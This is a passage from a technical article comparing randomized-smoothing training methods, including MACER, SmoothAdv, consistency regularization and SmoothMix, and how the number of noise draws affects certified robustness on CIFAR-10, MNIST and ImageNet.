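$$-\log \hat z_y + \lambda\,\max\Big(\frac{\gamma\sigma}{2} - \hat R,\; 0\Big)$$

Images that the averaged scores misclassify incur only the cross-entropy loss and no penalty, since a larger radius around a wrong prediction is no use. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ sets the target. On CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues used $k = 16$ and $\gamma = 8$, with $\lambda = 12$ at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 4$ at $\sigma = 0.5$.

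The radius in step 3 is only a training signal. It comes from 16 draws, with no allowance for sampling error, so it is not a certified radius. The trained network still goes through the usual certification with hard votes.

Votes have no useful gradient, so MACER has to use soft scores. To bring them closer to votes, it multiplies the raw outputs by $\beta = 16$ before the softmax when it computes the penalty. With two classes whose raw outputs differ by 0.2, this raises the higher score from 0.55 to 0.96. Sharpening the scores partly answers Jeong and Shin's objection that soft scores rule out classifiers that are unanimous without being confident. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it raised the ACR from 0.513 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.556 at $\beta = 16$, but the ACR fell back to 0.517 at $\beta = 64$.

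### Why MACER needs a hinge

The penalty is a hinge that falls linearly as the radius grows and stays at zero once the radius reaches the target. $\Phi^{-1}$ becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1, which causes trouble for the simpler approach of subtracting the radius from the loss to maximize it.

The table shows this for two classes when every draw gives the correct class the same unsharpened score. The last two columns show how fast each quantity improves as the gap between the two raw outputs grows, and this rate drives the weight update.

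| Average score | Slope of the radius in the score | Pull from cross-entropy | Pull from the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5σ | 0.5 | 0.63σ |
| 0.9 | 5.7σ | 0.1 | 0.51σ |
| 0.99 | 38σ | 0.01 | 0.37σ |
| 0.999 | 297σ | 0.001 | 0.30σ |

Zhai and colleagues describe the problem as exploding gradients. In exact arithmetic, the gradient with respect to the raw outputs doesn't explode, because the softmax flattens out about as fast as $\Phi^{-1}$ steepens. But a computer has to multiply a huge number by a tiny one, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a score close enough to 1 to exactly 1. The radius then becomes infinite, and its gradient becomes infinity times zero.

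The hinge sets the penalty to zero well before that. With $\gamma = 8$, the target radius is $4\sigma$, which corresponds to an average score of 0.99997 when there are two classes. The slope there is steep, about 7,500σ, but Zhai and colleagues prove that it stays bounded for any number of classes.

The target also has to be high enough. At $\sigma = 0.25$, lowering $\gamma$ from 8 to 2 reduced the ACR from 0.556 to 0.455. The penalty stops once the soft radius reaches the target, which is $4\sigma$ for $\gamma = 8$ and one $\sigma$ for $\gamma = 2$. CERTIFY can return a radius of at most $3.81\sigma$ from 100,000 draws, so a target above $4\sigma$ offers little gain. Doubling $\gamma$ to 16 lowered the ACR to 0.534.

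The table also shows that cross-entropy has almost no effect on an image whose correct class averages 0.999, although raising the vote share from there can still add a lot of radius. The radius penalty is still nearly half as strong at 0.999 as it is at 0.5. As expected, going from no penalty to $\lambda = 16$ on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$ raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 32% to 46% and lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 82% to 78%.

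### How many draws MACER needs

Zhai and colleagues varied $k$ from 1 to 16 on CIFAR-10 and kept the other settings fixed:

| Draws $k$ | σ = 0.25: radius 0 | σ = 0.25: radius 0.5 | σ = 0.25: ACR | σ = 0.5: radius 0 | σ = 0.5: radius 1 | σ = 0.5: ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 45% | 0.448 | 36% | 12% | 0.306 |
| 2 | 81% | 53% | 0.519 | 60% | 28% | 0.589 |
| 4 | 79% | 55% | 0.517 | 60% | 34% | 0.665 |
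| 8 | 78% | 57% | 0.538 | 61% | 37% | 0.699 |
| 16 | 81% | 59% | 0.556 | 60% | 38% | 0.712 |

About two thirds of the improvement in ACR comes from the second draw, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ four draws did no better than two. Accuracy at radius 0 hardly changes after the second draw, so later draws mostly help at larger radii.

Every run in the table includes the radius penalty with $\lambda = 12$, so the top row does not show the result of ordinary one-draw training. With a single draw, the soft "radius" depends only on how confident the network is on one noisy copy. The penalty then rewards extreme confidence on whichever copies the network gets right, regardless of whether its predictions on other copies of the image agree.

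At $\sigma = 0.5$, training with MACER's penalty on one draw gave an ACR of 0.306, well below the 0.491 that plain one-draw training scored in the same paper. The penalty in this ablation was also three times as strong as the one Zhai and colleagues chose for their main network at that noise level. The ablation shows that MACER's penalty needs at least two draws and works better with more, but it can't show how much a network trained without the penalty would gain from extra draws.

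### What the headline comparison mixes together

Zhai and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, running all of them on the same machine. Jeong and Shin later evaluated released networks again, which gives the last column:

| Training | Draws per step | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours | ACR, first report | ACR, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-draw | 1 | 31 | 150 | 1.3 | 0.416 | 0.424 |
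| SmoothAdv | 8 | 1,990 | 150 | 82.9 | 0.538 | 0.544 |
| MACER | 16 | 504 | 440 | 61.6 | 0.556 | 0.531 |

MACER's lead over SmoothAdv disappears in the last column. Jeong and Shin traced the discrepancy to the test images. The MACER code evaluated 500 consecutive images by default, while they used all 10,000. In their results, SmoothAdv also led at the other two noise levels, by 0.717 to 0.691 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.785 to 0.744 at $\sigma = 1$.

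Both methods still beat one-draw training comfortably, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of extra draws alone. One-draw training is MACER with $k = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, so the top and bottom rows differ in the number of draws, the objective and the length of training.

Other MACER runs help separate these factors. Cutting training from 440 epochs to 150 lowered the ACR on the original test images from 0.556 to 0.531. (The re-evaluated 440-epoch network also scored 0.531, by coincidence.) Removing the penalty while keeping all 16 draws gave 0.488. So about half of the original 0.140 gap remains without the penalty, and some of that half may come from longer training.

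The split is very different at $\sigma = 0.5$, where one-draw training scored 0.491, 16 draws without the penalty scored 0.515, and 16 draws with it scored 0.726. Nearly 90% of the gap between the first and last scores depends on the penalty. There is no run of one-draw training for 440 epochs with MACER's other settings, which would settle the matter.

MACER took 16 times as long per epoch as one-draw training, as expected from its 16 network runs per image. SmoothAdv with eight draws and ten search steps took 63 times as long. It needs 88 runs per image, 80 for the search and eight for the update.

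But these ratios depend on the hardware and the code. On another graphics card, at $\sigma = 0.5$, Jeong and Shin measured 4.6 hours for one-draw training, 23.1 for SmoothAdv and 14.1 for MACER. MACER also used 9.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 3 for the other two, probably because it stores all the noisy copies until it has averaged their scores.

On ImageNet, MACER used only two draws. It took 118 hours and reached an ACR of 0.544, while one-draw training took 54 hours and reached 0.470.

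### Extra draws with the loss unchanged

Neither method shows the effect of taking more draws without changing the one-draw loss. The most careful study of this question concerns ordinary image augmentation, such as random flips and crops. In *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) put $n$ differently augmented copies of each image in a batch and averaged the losses. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each $n$, so that poor settings for one value of $n$ wouldn't determine the result.

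They first kept the number of different images in a batch fixed and let the batch grow with $n$. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, 16 copies reached 74.3% test accuracy and one copy reached 74.1%. On ImageNet, eight copies reached 78.4% and one copy reached 77.9%. Training with more copies took fewer epochs but more total computation, eight times as much on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet.

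They then kept the batch size fixed, so more copies meant fewer different images in each batch. By the variance formula for averaged losses, this should make the gradient noisier. Training loss did fall more slowly, but test accuracy improved. With batches of 1,024 on CIFAR-100, four copies reached 73.7% after 400,000 updates and one copy reached 72.1%, with the same computation. With batches of 64, the benefit levelled off at about four copies, and large values of $n$ usually needed more updates.

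Fort and colleagues conclude that gradient noise from the choice of images in the batch helps the network do well on new images, while gradient noise from augmentation hurts. The benefit of extra copies appeared only at high learning rates, which suggests that augmentation noise makes training less stable there. So although the variance formula is correct for the gradient, the batch with the least gradient noise doesn't necessarily produce the best classifier.

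Their networks saw no heavy Gaussian noise, and they didn't measure certified radii. Still, there is evidence that the finding carries over. Sun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with four noise draws per image and the losses averaged. Their results sit beside the re-evaluated one-draw networks and MACER without its penalty in this table:

| Noise and training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.5 | ACR |
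|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, 1 draw | 76.6% | 42.2% | 25.1% | 0% | 0.424 |
| σ = 0.25, 4 draws, losses averaged | 81.3% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0% | 0.486 |
| σ = 0.25, 16 draws, scores averaged | 82% | 51% | 32% | 0% | 0.488 |
| σ = 0.5, 1 draw | 65.7% | 42.8% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 0.525 |
| σ = 0.5, 4 draws, losses averaged | 68.7% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| σ = 0.5, 16 draws, scores averaged | 69% | 44% | 31% | 6% | 0.515 |

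At $\sigma = 0.25$, training on four draws with the old loss did about as well as training on 16 draws with averaged scores. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the four-draw network did better, and the averaged-score network did worse than even the one-draw network at radius 1.5. This would be expected if averaging the scores neglects badly misclassified draws, since those draws matter most at large radii.

The three sets of networks come from different papers, and the MACER runs used a lower starting learning rate, so small differences in the table mean little. The test images probably don't explain the weak result for averaged scores, because if those runs used the same 500 images as the main MACER results, the choice of images made their results look better.

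At $\sigma = 1$ the extra draws didn't raise the ACR, which was 0.534 with four draws and 0.542 with one. Accuracy rose at small radii and fell at large ones. This comparison is less reliable because the one-draw accuracies at this noise level are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests they came from only 500 images.

These results, together with the gains that Mohapatra and colleagues found at 10 and 25 draws, suggest that a few extra draws help at moderate noise even when the objective stays the same. Much of the apparent benefit of averaging scores may come from steadier gradients.

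### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the strongest methods on CIFAR-10 usually used four draws per image. Sun and colleagues did the same for the method in their ICML 2025 paper. To show that concentrating on easy images can produce a record ACR, they discard hard images partway through training and sample the easiest ones more often.

They also change the noise. For each draw that the network classifies correctly, they search for another noise value of the same length that makes the network fail. Draws that the network already gets wrong stay unchanged. Unlike SmoothAdv, which moves the image, this search moves each of these draws separately and keeps the image fixed. They fix the length because Gaussian noise values of equal length are equally probable, but the selected draws are no longer a fair sample of the noise.

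This search has a large effect with the number of draws held at four. At $\sigma = 0.25$ on CIFAR-10, it raised the ACR from 0.486 to 0.537 without any of the other changes. Certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rose from 32.4% to 44.3%, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 81.3% to 76.7%.

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues went back to one draw per image at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and used two at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 0.5$ their ACR was 0.842, compared with 0.733 for ordinary noise training and 0.824 for SmoothAdv, which also used one draw there. Choosing a difficult draw thus gave a much higher ACR than plain one-draw training, and both their method and SmoothAdv achieved their gains without averaging over draws.

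*Dual Randomized Smoothing* takes many draws before training instead of during it. The method trains a second network to choose a noise level for each image. To make the training labels, it tries several levels on every training image, estimates the certified radius at each from 100 draws, and records the level with the largest radius. This takes much less computation than 100 draws in every epoch, because the method takes the draws only once per image and noise level and no gradient has to pass through them.

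*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applies MACER's penalty outside image classification. It trains a shared network that moves several agents to their destinations while an attacker can alter what they observe. After each ordinary training update, the method adds several noise draws to the observations, estimates how far the preferred action leads the runner-up, and takes a small extra step to enlarge the certified radius. The paper uses MACER rather than SmoothAdv because SmoothAdv's search would have roughly doubled the computation needed for training. The penalty gave the largest mean certified radius in the paper's experiments, 0.207.

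At the other extreme, Lin and colleagues treat the need for training noise as a limitation to remove, and their Laplace-Bridged Smoothing uses no noise draws in training. But its radii aren't certificates for the smoothed classifier, so it gives no reason to think that training can do without noise.

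## Penalising disagreement between draws

When a training step runs the network on two noisy copies of an image, it can also check whether the two sets of scores match. The certified radius depends on how consistently the noisy copies get the same answer, so this is a natural thing to train for. The one-draw loss already rewards agreement, but only in the correct class's score and with a strength that nobody can adjust. The consistency regularization of Jeong and Shin adds an explicit penalty:

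1. Take $m$ noise draws for an image and run the network on each noisy copy.
2. Average the $m$ sets of scores, and call the result $\bar F$.
3. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy on each copy and take the mean.
4. Add a penalty for the distance of each copy's scores from $\bar F$, and another for an undecided $\bar F$.

The loss for one image is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar F\,\|\,F(x+\varepsilon_i)\big)\Big] + \eta\,H(\bar F)$$

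The KL divergence, $\sum_c \bar F_c \log\big(\bar F_c/F_c(x+\varepsilon_i)\big)$, is zero when a copy's scores equal the average and grows as they differ more. The entropy $H(\bar F) = -\sum_c \bar F_c\log \bar F_c$ is zero when the average gives one class a score of 1, and largest when all classes score equally. Jeong and Shin usually fix $\eta$ at 0.5 and adjust only $\lambda$.

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 0.9 on one draw and 0.5 on the other. The average is 0.7 and the mean divergence is 0.118. With $\lambda = 10$, the disagreement penalty adds 1.18 to a cross-entropy of 0.40, so it makes up most of the loss.

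With two classes and small disagreements between draws, the divergence averages about $\mathrm{Var}(p)/2\mu(1-\mu)$, where $p$ is the correct class's score and $\mu$ its mean. The agreement term implicit in the one-draw loss is about $\mathrm{Var}(p)/2\mu^2$. The two are equal at $\mu = 0.5$, but at $\mu = 0.99$ the explicit penalty is 99 times as large, even with $\lambda = 1$. The explicit penalty is therefore strongest for images that already have a high average score, where a small increase in vote share adds the most radius.

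### Why one draw is not enough

With $m = 1$, the average equals the single copy's scores, so the divergence is zero and the loss does not penalise disagreement.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jeong and Shin gave both penalty terms the same weight $\lambda$, so their sum was the cross-entropy between each copy's scores and the average. At $m = 1$ the entropy term remains, and it rewards confidence on one noisy copy whether or not the answer is right. The earlier version said that the whole penalty vanishes at $m = 1$, which the published version corrects.

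For the equal-weight form, one can work out exactly how the penalty depends on $m$. Let $F$ and $F'$ be the scores on two independent draws. Expanding the average gives an expected penalty of

$$\lambda\Big(E[H(F)] + \Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)\,E\big[\mathrm{KL}(F'\,\|\,F)\big]\Big)$$

The disagreement term is zero with one draw and has half its full strength with two, three quarters with four and seven eighths with eight. Going from two draws to eight therefore multiplies it by only 1.75.

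### What perfect agreement achieves

Jeong and Shin start from the certified error at a radius $r$, the share of images that the smoothed classifier either gets wrong or gets right with a certified radius below $r$. They call the first part the natural error and the second the robust error. An image counts towards the robust error only if its winning class has a vote share below $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. If the network returns identical scores on every noisy copy of each image, the winning class always has a vote share of 1, so the robust error is zero at every radius.

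This argument does not depend on the correct class. A network that gives every image the same answer has no robust error, but its natural error is very high. Exact agreement forces this outcome. Because Gaussian noise can reach any point, identical scores on almost every noisy copy of one image would mean identical scores almost everywhere. A useful classifier can only approach perfect agreement, and the cross-entropy term has to stop it from getting too close.

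Short of perfect agreement, the penalty and the vote can come apart, as a reviewer of Jeong and Shin's paper pointed out. Here are some two-class cases with two equally likely draws:

| Correct-class scores | Divergence | Entropy of the average | Votes for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0002 | 0.693 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.155 | 0.562 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.673 | 2 of 2 |
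| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.199 | 0 of 2 |

The draws in the top row nearly agree on the scores but split the vote. In the next row the vote is unanimous, and the penalty is hundreds of times larger.

The entropy term helps with the near-tie. Let $K$ be the divergence averaged over all noise and $\mu$ the average score of the leading class, again with two classes. A draw that votes against the leader gives it at most 1/2, and so has a divergence of at least $\log 2 - H(\bar F)$. The share of dissenting votes is therefore at most

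$$\frac{K}{\log 2 - H(\bar F)}$$

With $K = 0.01$, the bound allows at most 2.7% of votes to dissent when $\mu = 0.9$, but nearly half when $\mu = 0.6$. A small divergence guarantees a large radius only if the average is also fairly decisive.

Tests on MNIST at $\sigma = 1$ support keeping the entropy term. Without a penalty, the ACR was 1.620. The equal-weight form with $\lambda = 20$ reached 1.750, while the divergence alone reached 1.713 at the best of three weights. Penalising the squared difference between two draws' scores gave 1.677 at a weight of 20, but only 1.570 at a weight of 100, which is worse than no penalty. Jeong and Shin found that, without the entropy term, large weights often pushed the predictions towards a tie between all classes.

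### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$. The consistency rows use two draws per step and the equal-weight form. The second row shows results for the four-draw network that Sun and colleagues trained on the ordinary loss.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 draw | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
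| 4 draws, losses averaged | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| 2 draws, consistency, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.725 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% |
| 2 draws, consistency, $\lambda = 20$ | 0.737 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% |

With $\lambda = 20$, training took 8.7 hours instead of 4.6, about as expected from running the network twice per image, and peak memory stayed at 2.9 gigabytes. SmoothAdv took well over twice as long on the same card.

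Little of the gain can come from the extra draw alone. Four draws without a penalty raised the ACR by 0.037, while two draws with the stronger penalty raised it by 0.212. At $\sigma = 0.25$, however, extra draws alone could account for up to half of the gain. The ACR there was 0.424 with one draw, 0.486 with four unpenalised draws and 0.551 with the penalty.

The lower weight seems better for most purposes. It loses only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy at radius 0 and still gets nearly all of the ACR. Doubling the weight lowers accuracy by another 5.8 points at radius 0 and by 2.2 at radius 0.5, but raises it by 1.4 at radius 1 and 4.2 at radius 1.5.

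These are single training runs, which another reviewer criticised. But later evaluations of the published form with $\lambda = 10$ gave ACRs of 0.720 and 0.716, so the result is reproducible. With $\lambda$ left at 20, the method also raised the ACR on two smaller networks, from 0.524 to 0.699 on one and from 0.494 to 0.679 on the other. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, a weight of 10 raised the ACR from 0.733 to 0.809, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 57% to 54%.

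The method was still in use in 2025, when *Dual Randomized Smoothing* applied it in training the network that sets each image's noise level, on the grounds that it was the fastest of the competitive options.

### Which images pay for the agreement

The penalty pulls the prediction for each noisy copy towards the average prediction, whichever class that favours. If the network classifies most noisy copies of a cat as "dog", the penalty pushes the remaining copies towards "dog" too. Cross-entropy pushes them towards "cat", but the penalty can outweigh it when $\lambda$ is large.

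The measurements of Sun and colleagues fit this account. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, consistency regularization left more images with vote shares near 1, and more with vote shares near 0, than four-draw training on the ordinary loss. Both methods had a certified accuracy of 57.6% at radius 0.25. The ordinary loss did better at smaller radii, and consistency regularization did better at larger ones.

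Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each image affects the network's weights during training, using the average length of its gradient. With the ordinary loss, this was 22.7 for images whose correct class had less than half of the vote and 10.1 for the others. With the penalty, the figures were 19.3 and 15.0, so training effort had shifted towards images that the smoothed classifier already got right.

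Turning up the weight on MNIST at $\sigma = 1$ shows where this leads:

| Weight $\lambda$ | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.620 | 96.4% | 79.9% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 1.707 | 96.0% | 81.0% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 1.741 | 95.0% | 79.5% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 1.750 | 92.5% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| 35 | 1.654 | 81.6% | 66.7% | 31.4% |
| 40 | 0.432 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

At a weight of 40, the network predicts the same digit for every image. It is right on the 11.3% of test images that show that digit, and it certifies each of them at the largest radius CERTIFY can return, $3.81\sigma$. Multiplying 11.3% by 3.81 gives the ACR in the bottom row, up to rounding. Jeong and Shin regard this behaviour as desirable in a term that trades accuracy for robustness. It is at least predictable, but the drop between weights of 35 and 40 is so steep that anyone tuning the weight should watch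 accuracy at radius 0 as well as the ACR.

### Two draws are nearly enough

Jeong and Shin also varied the number of draws on MNIST, with $\lambda = 20$:

| Draws per step | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.5 | ACR, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.930 | 1.665 | 1.750 |
| 4 | 0.931 | 1.672 | 1.762 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 1.670 | 1.771 |

Draws beyond the second made almost no difference at the two lower noise levels. At $\sigma = 1$, going from two draws to eight gave a gain of 0.021. This is larger than the standard deviation between random seeds, which was 0.0025 with two draws, but it is small for four times as many network runs.

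The second draw makes disagreement measurable. Two draws give only a rough estimate of the disagreement on any one image, but training uses thousands of such pairs, so the errors average out as they do for the one-draw gradient. By the formula above, more draws also strengthen the disagreement term, though never to more than twice its two-draw level. A method that needs an accurate average for each image, such as MACER, benefits more from a larger $m$.

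MNIST is an easy dataset, and Jeong and Shin did not repeat this comparison on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results show that two draws can be enough for strong performance there, but not how much four or eight would add.

### Lower but steadier confidence

To see what the penalty does to the scores, Jeong and Shin took one MNIST test image, added 10,000 different noise draws, and recorded

$$\log F_y(x+\varepsilon) - \max_{c\ne y}\log F_c(x+\varepsilon)$$

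for each. This is the score gap between the true class and its strongest rival, on a logarithmic scale. If it is negative, the draw votes for the wrong class.

The network trained with the penalty had smaller but less variable gaps than the others. MACER's gaps spread over a far wider range, and the scale of its plot runs to 800, compared with 12 for most of the other methods. Jeong and Shin attribute this to MACER's objective, which keeps increasing the top class's lead and can make the network's raw outputs arbitrarily large.

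A hard vote depends only on whether each gap is positive, not on its size, so a narrow distribution just above zero can give a larger certified radius than a wide one with a much higher mean. If the gaps were normally distributed, about 0.1% of draws would give the wrong vote with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, compared with about 7% with mean 6 and standard deviation 4.

A reviewer objected that the gap in scores is different from the distance to the decision boundary, which also depends on how quickly the scores change with the image. This is true of the base classifier, but the objection is weaker for the smoothed classifier, because the radius formula depends only on the share of draws with a positive gap. The more serious limitation is that the plots cover a single image of a handwritten digit.

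### Stability training

Li, Chen and colleagues proposed a similar-looking penalty in 2019, called stability training. It compares a noisy copy with the clean image:

$$-\log F_y(x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(F(x),\,F(x+\varepsilon)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the two sets of scores. Each step runs the network twice, as consistency regularization does with $m = 2$, but only one of the two inputs is noisy, and the correct label applies only to the clean one.

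In Jeong and Shin's tests on CIFAR-10, this did not improve on one-draw training, even with the best of five weights at each noise level:

| Noise σ | One-draw | Stability training | Consistency, $\lambda = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.421 | 0.551 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.737 |
| 1 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.742 |

Penalty weights of 5 and above reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. On MNIST, stability training raised the average certified radius (ACR) slightly at every noise level, for example from 1.553 to 1.570 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

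Jeong and Shin attribute the poor results to training the network to do well on clean and noisy images at once. At these noise levels the two look very different to the network, and the clean image has no real influence on the vote, so part of the training goes into a task the certificate doesn't measure. The noisy copy also has no label of its own. The network learns to classify it only by matching its own answer on the clean image, which is often wrong early in training. The method differs from consistency regularization in both respects, and the experiments don't test them separately, so either could be responsible.

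### SmoothMix

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, compare predictions at different places instead of on different draws. They noticed that smoothed classifiers are often very sure of themselves on adversarial images. For a CIFAR-10 network at $\sigma = 0.5$, the leading wrong class had 24% of the vote on average at the original test images. At adversarial images up to a distance of 5 away, it had 82%. Many of these images contain no convincing sign of the wrong class, so Jeong and colleagues train the network to be less certain on the way there:

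1. Take $m$ noise draws and average the network's scores over them at the image $x$, giving $\bar F(x)$.
2. Move the image $T$ steps of length $\alpha$, each in the direction that lowers the correct class's average score fastest. Call the end point $\tilde x$. Unlike SmoothAdv, the search has no distance limit apart from the total length of its steps.
3. Pick a random ratio $\rho$ between 0 and 1/2, and blend the two images into $(1-\rho)\,x + \rho\,\tilde x$.
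4. Blend the target in the same way, mixing $\bar F(x)$ with equal scores for all classes in the ratio $1-\rho$ to $\rho$.
5. Add the same $m$ draws to the original and to the blended image. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the original, with its true label, plus $\eta$ times the cross-entropy on the blend, with its blended target.

The ratio stops at 1/2 because the end point sometimes looks like a real example of another class, and training the network to assign equal probability to every class there could then be harmful. An optional variant replaces $x$ in the final loss with the image after the first search step, which adds a mild form of SmoothAdv with almost no extra computation.

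Jeong and colleagues argue that a confident wrong region takes up space that the original image's certified ball could occupy. This is possible in principle, because two certified balls with different predictions can't overlap. But 82% of the vote at $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a radius of only 0.46, and a ball of that size five units away leaves plenty of room for the ball around $x$ to grow. The benefit more likely comes from the blended images, which discourage confident wrong answers much closer to $x$.

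On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, SmoothMix with two draws reached an ACR of 0.715, or 0.737 with the optional variant. Consistency regularization with $\lambda = 10$ reached 0.720 in the same comparison. The variant's 0.737 equals the earlier result for $\lambda = 20$, with better accuracy at radius 0 (61.8% against 59.0%). However, SmoothMix requires a four-step search, which brings its total to about 12 network runs per image, compared with two for consistency regularization.

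Its dependence on the number of draws is quite different. These are the results on MNIST at $\sigma = 1$:

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-draw, no SmoothMix | 1.620 | 96.4% | 79.9% | 10.8% |
| SmoothMix, 1 draw | 1.744 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 23.2% |
| SmoothMix, 2 draws | 1.776 | 95.3% | 79.8% | 24.0% |
| SmoothMix, 4 draws | 1.789 | 95.5% | 80.7% | 24.1% |
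| SmoothMix, 8 draws | 1.788 | 95.9% | 81.0% | 23.3% |

A single draw gives nearly three quarters of the gain, because the method needs a second image rather than a second draw. Extra draws mostly recover accuracy at small radii, and the ACR stops rising at four draws. For ImageNet, Jeong and colleagues used one draw and one search step and got an ACR of 0.846 at $\sigma = 0.5$, compared with 0.733 for one-draw training.

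### Are averaged scores a bad target?

Jeong and Shin present their penalty as an alternative to the averaged scores in SmoothAdv and MACER. They object to those scores because a large radius does not require high confidence. This could matter a good deal on hard images, where high confidence may not be achievable.

The objection is mathematically correct, but it also applies to their own loss, which keeps the one-draw cross-entropy. That term still rewards higher scores after the vote is unanimous, and the entropy term directly encourages confidence. The reference point $\bar F$ is also an average of scores.

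Averaged scores also have advantages as a training target, because they have a usable gradient and a high enough average for the correct class guarantees that class a high vote share. Agreement alone does not ensure this, since the draws can agree on the wrong class. Systems like PixelDP already predict from averaged scores, so those scores are the right quantity to train.

The results are mixed. Consistency regularization clearly beat MACER on MNIST and at two of the three noise levels on CIFAR-10, with a near tie at $\sigma = 1$. But SmoothAdv had a higher ACR than consistency regularization at all three noise levels on MNIST, at both levels tested on ImageNet, and at $\sigma = 1$ on CIFAR-10 (0.785 to 0.742). ImageNet is the hardest of these datasets, so any handicap from demanding confidence should have been most visible there. SmoothAdv's search may be making up for a flawed target,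 but the target can't be a very serious obstacle.

Adding the consistency penalty to the best SmoothAdv network at $\sigma = 1$ also raised its ACR on CIFAR-10 from 0.785 to 0.799 in the earlier version of the paper and to 0.816 in the published version.

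## Finding what limits certified accuracy and choosing the number of draws

Taking more noise draws in training fixes only some of the problems that can hold certified accuracy down. One set of recorded votes is usually enough to find out which problem a network has:

1. Take about 1,000 training images and 1,000 images that training never used. Run the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each and record the share of copies that got the correct class.
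2. Average these vote shares over the images. The result is the accuracy on one noisy copy.
3. Count the images whose correct class wins the vote. This gives the accuracy of the averaged prediction.
4. Plot the distribution of the vote shares.
5. Convert each vote share into a certified radius, and plot certified accuracy against radius.

Suppose the accuracy on one noisy copy is 70%. If every image has a vote share of 0.7, the smoothed classifier gets every image right, but no radius is larger than about 0.52σ. If 70% of the images have vote shares near 1 and the rest have vote shares near 0, the smoothed classifier gets only 70% right, but those images have large radii. Training for agreement could help a lot in the first case. In the second, the draws already agree, so the network needs to get more images right.

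| Pattern | Likely limit | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many training images have vote shares below 0.5 | Poor accuracy on noisy images | A larger network, longer training, less noise or a denoiser |
| Most images win the vote, but with shares too low for the target radius | Disagreement between draws | An agreement penalty or a search for difficult noise |
| Vote shares are much higher on training images than on new ones | Overfitting | More data, stronger augmentation or a pretrained network |
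| Vote shares are high, but certified accuracy rises when certification uses more draws | Too few test draws | More test draws, with no retraining |

A model trained without noise is an extreme case of poor accuracy on noisy images, and leaving noise out of training is just as harmful with other kinds of noise. Lin and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for methods that smooth with Laplace noise, certified against perturbations whose absolute pixel changes total at most 0.5. One of these methods certified 10.6% of images without training noise and 55.7% with it.

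Using too few test draws lowers certified accuracy much more than plain accuracy. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified one CIFAR-10 network with 300 draws and again with 1,000. Its plain accuracy rose from 81.14% to 81.20%, while its certified accuracy at radius 0.05 rose from 51.7% to 56.3%.

You can estimate the effect of a different number of test draws without running the network again. Sun and colleagues start from vote shares measured with 100,000 draws, calculate the share that a smaller sample would need for a given radius, and count the images above it. At σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 requires a true vote share of 0.69. To certify that radius with 100 draws and 99% confidence, the share measured in the sample must be about 0.81. For their network, this lowers the expected certified accuracy from 36.5%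 to 31.6%.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe a ten-class network with σ = 0.5 and a target radius of 0.5, which requires a vote share of 0.84.

| Vote share of the correct class | Radius it allows | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | none | 24% | 32% |
| 0.5 to 0.84 | 0 to 0.5 | 25% | 24% |
| 0.84 to 0.977 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 21% | 18% |
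| 0.977 to 0.9987 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Above 0.9987 | over 1.5 | 14% | 12% |
| *Accuracy on one noisy copy* | | 72% | 66% |
| *Accuracy of the averaged prediction* | | 76% | 68% |
| *Certified accuracy at radius 0.5* | | 51% | 44% |

If the network did as well on new images as on training images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would rise by only 7 points and nearly half of the images would still fail, so overfitting is not the main problem here.

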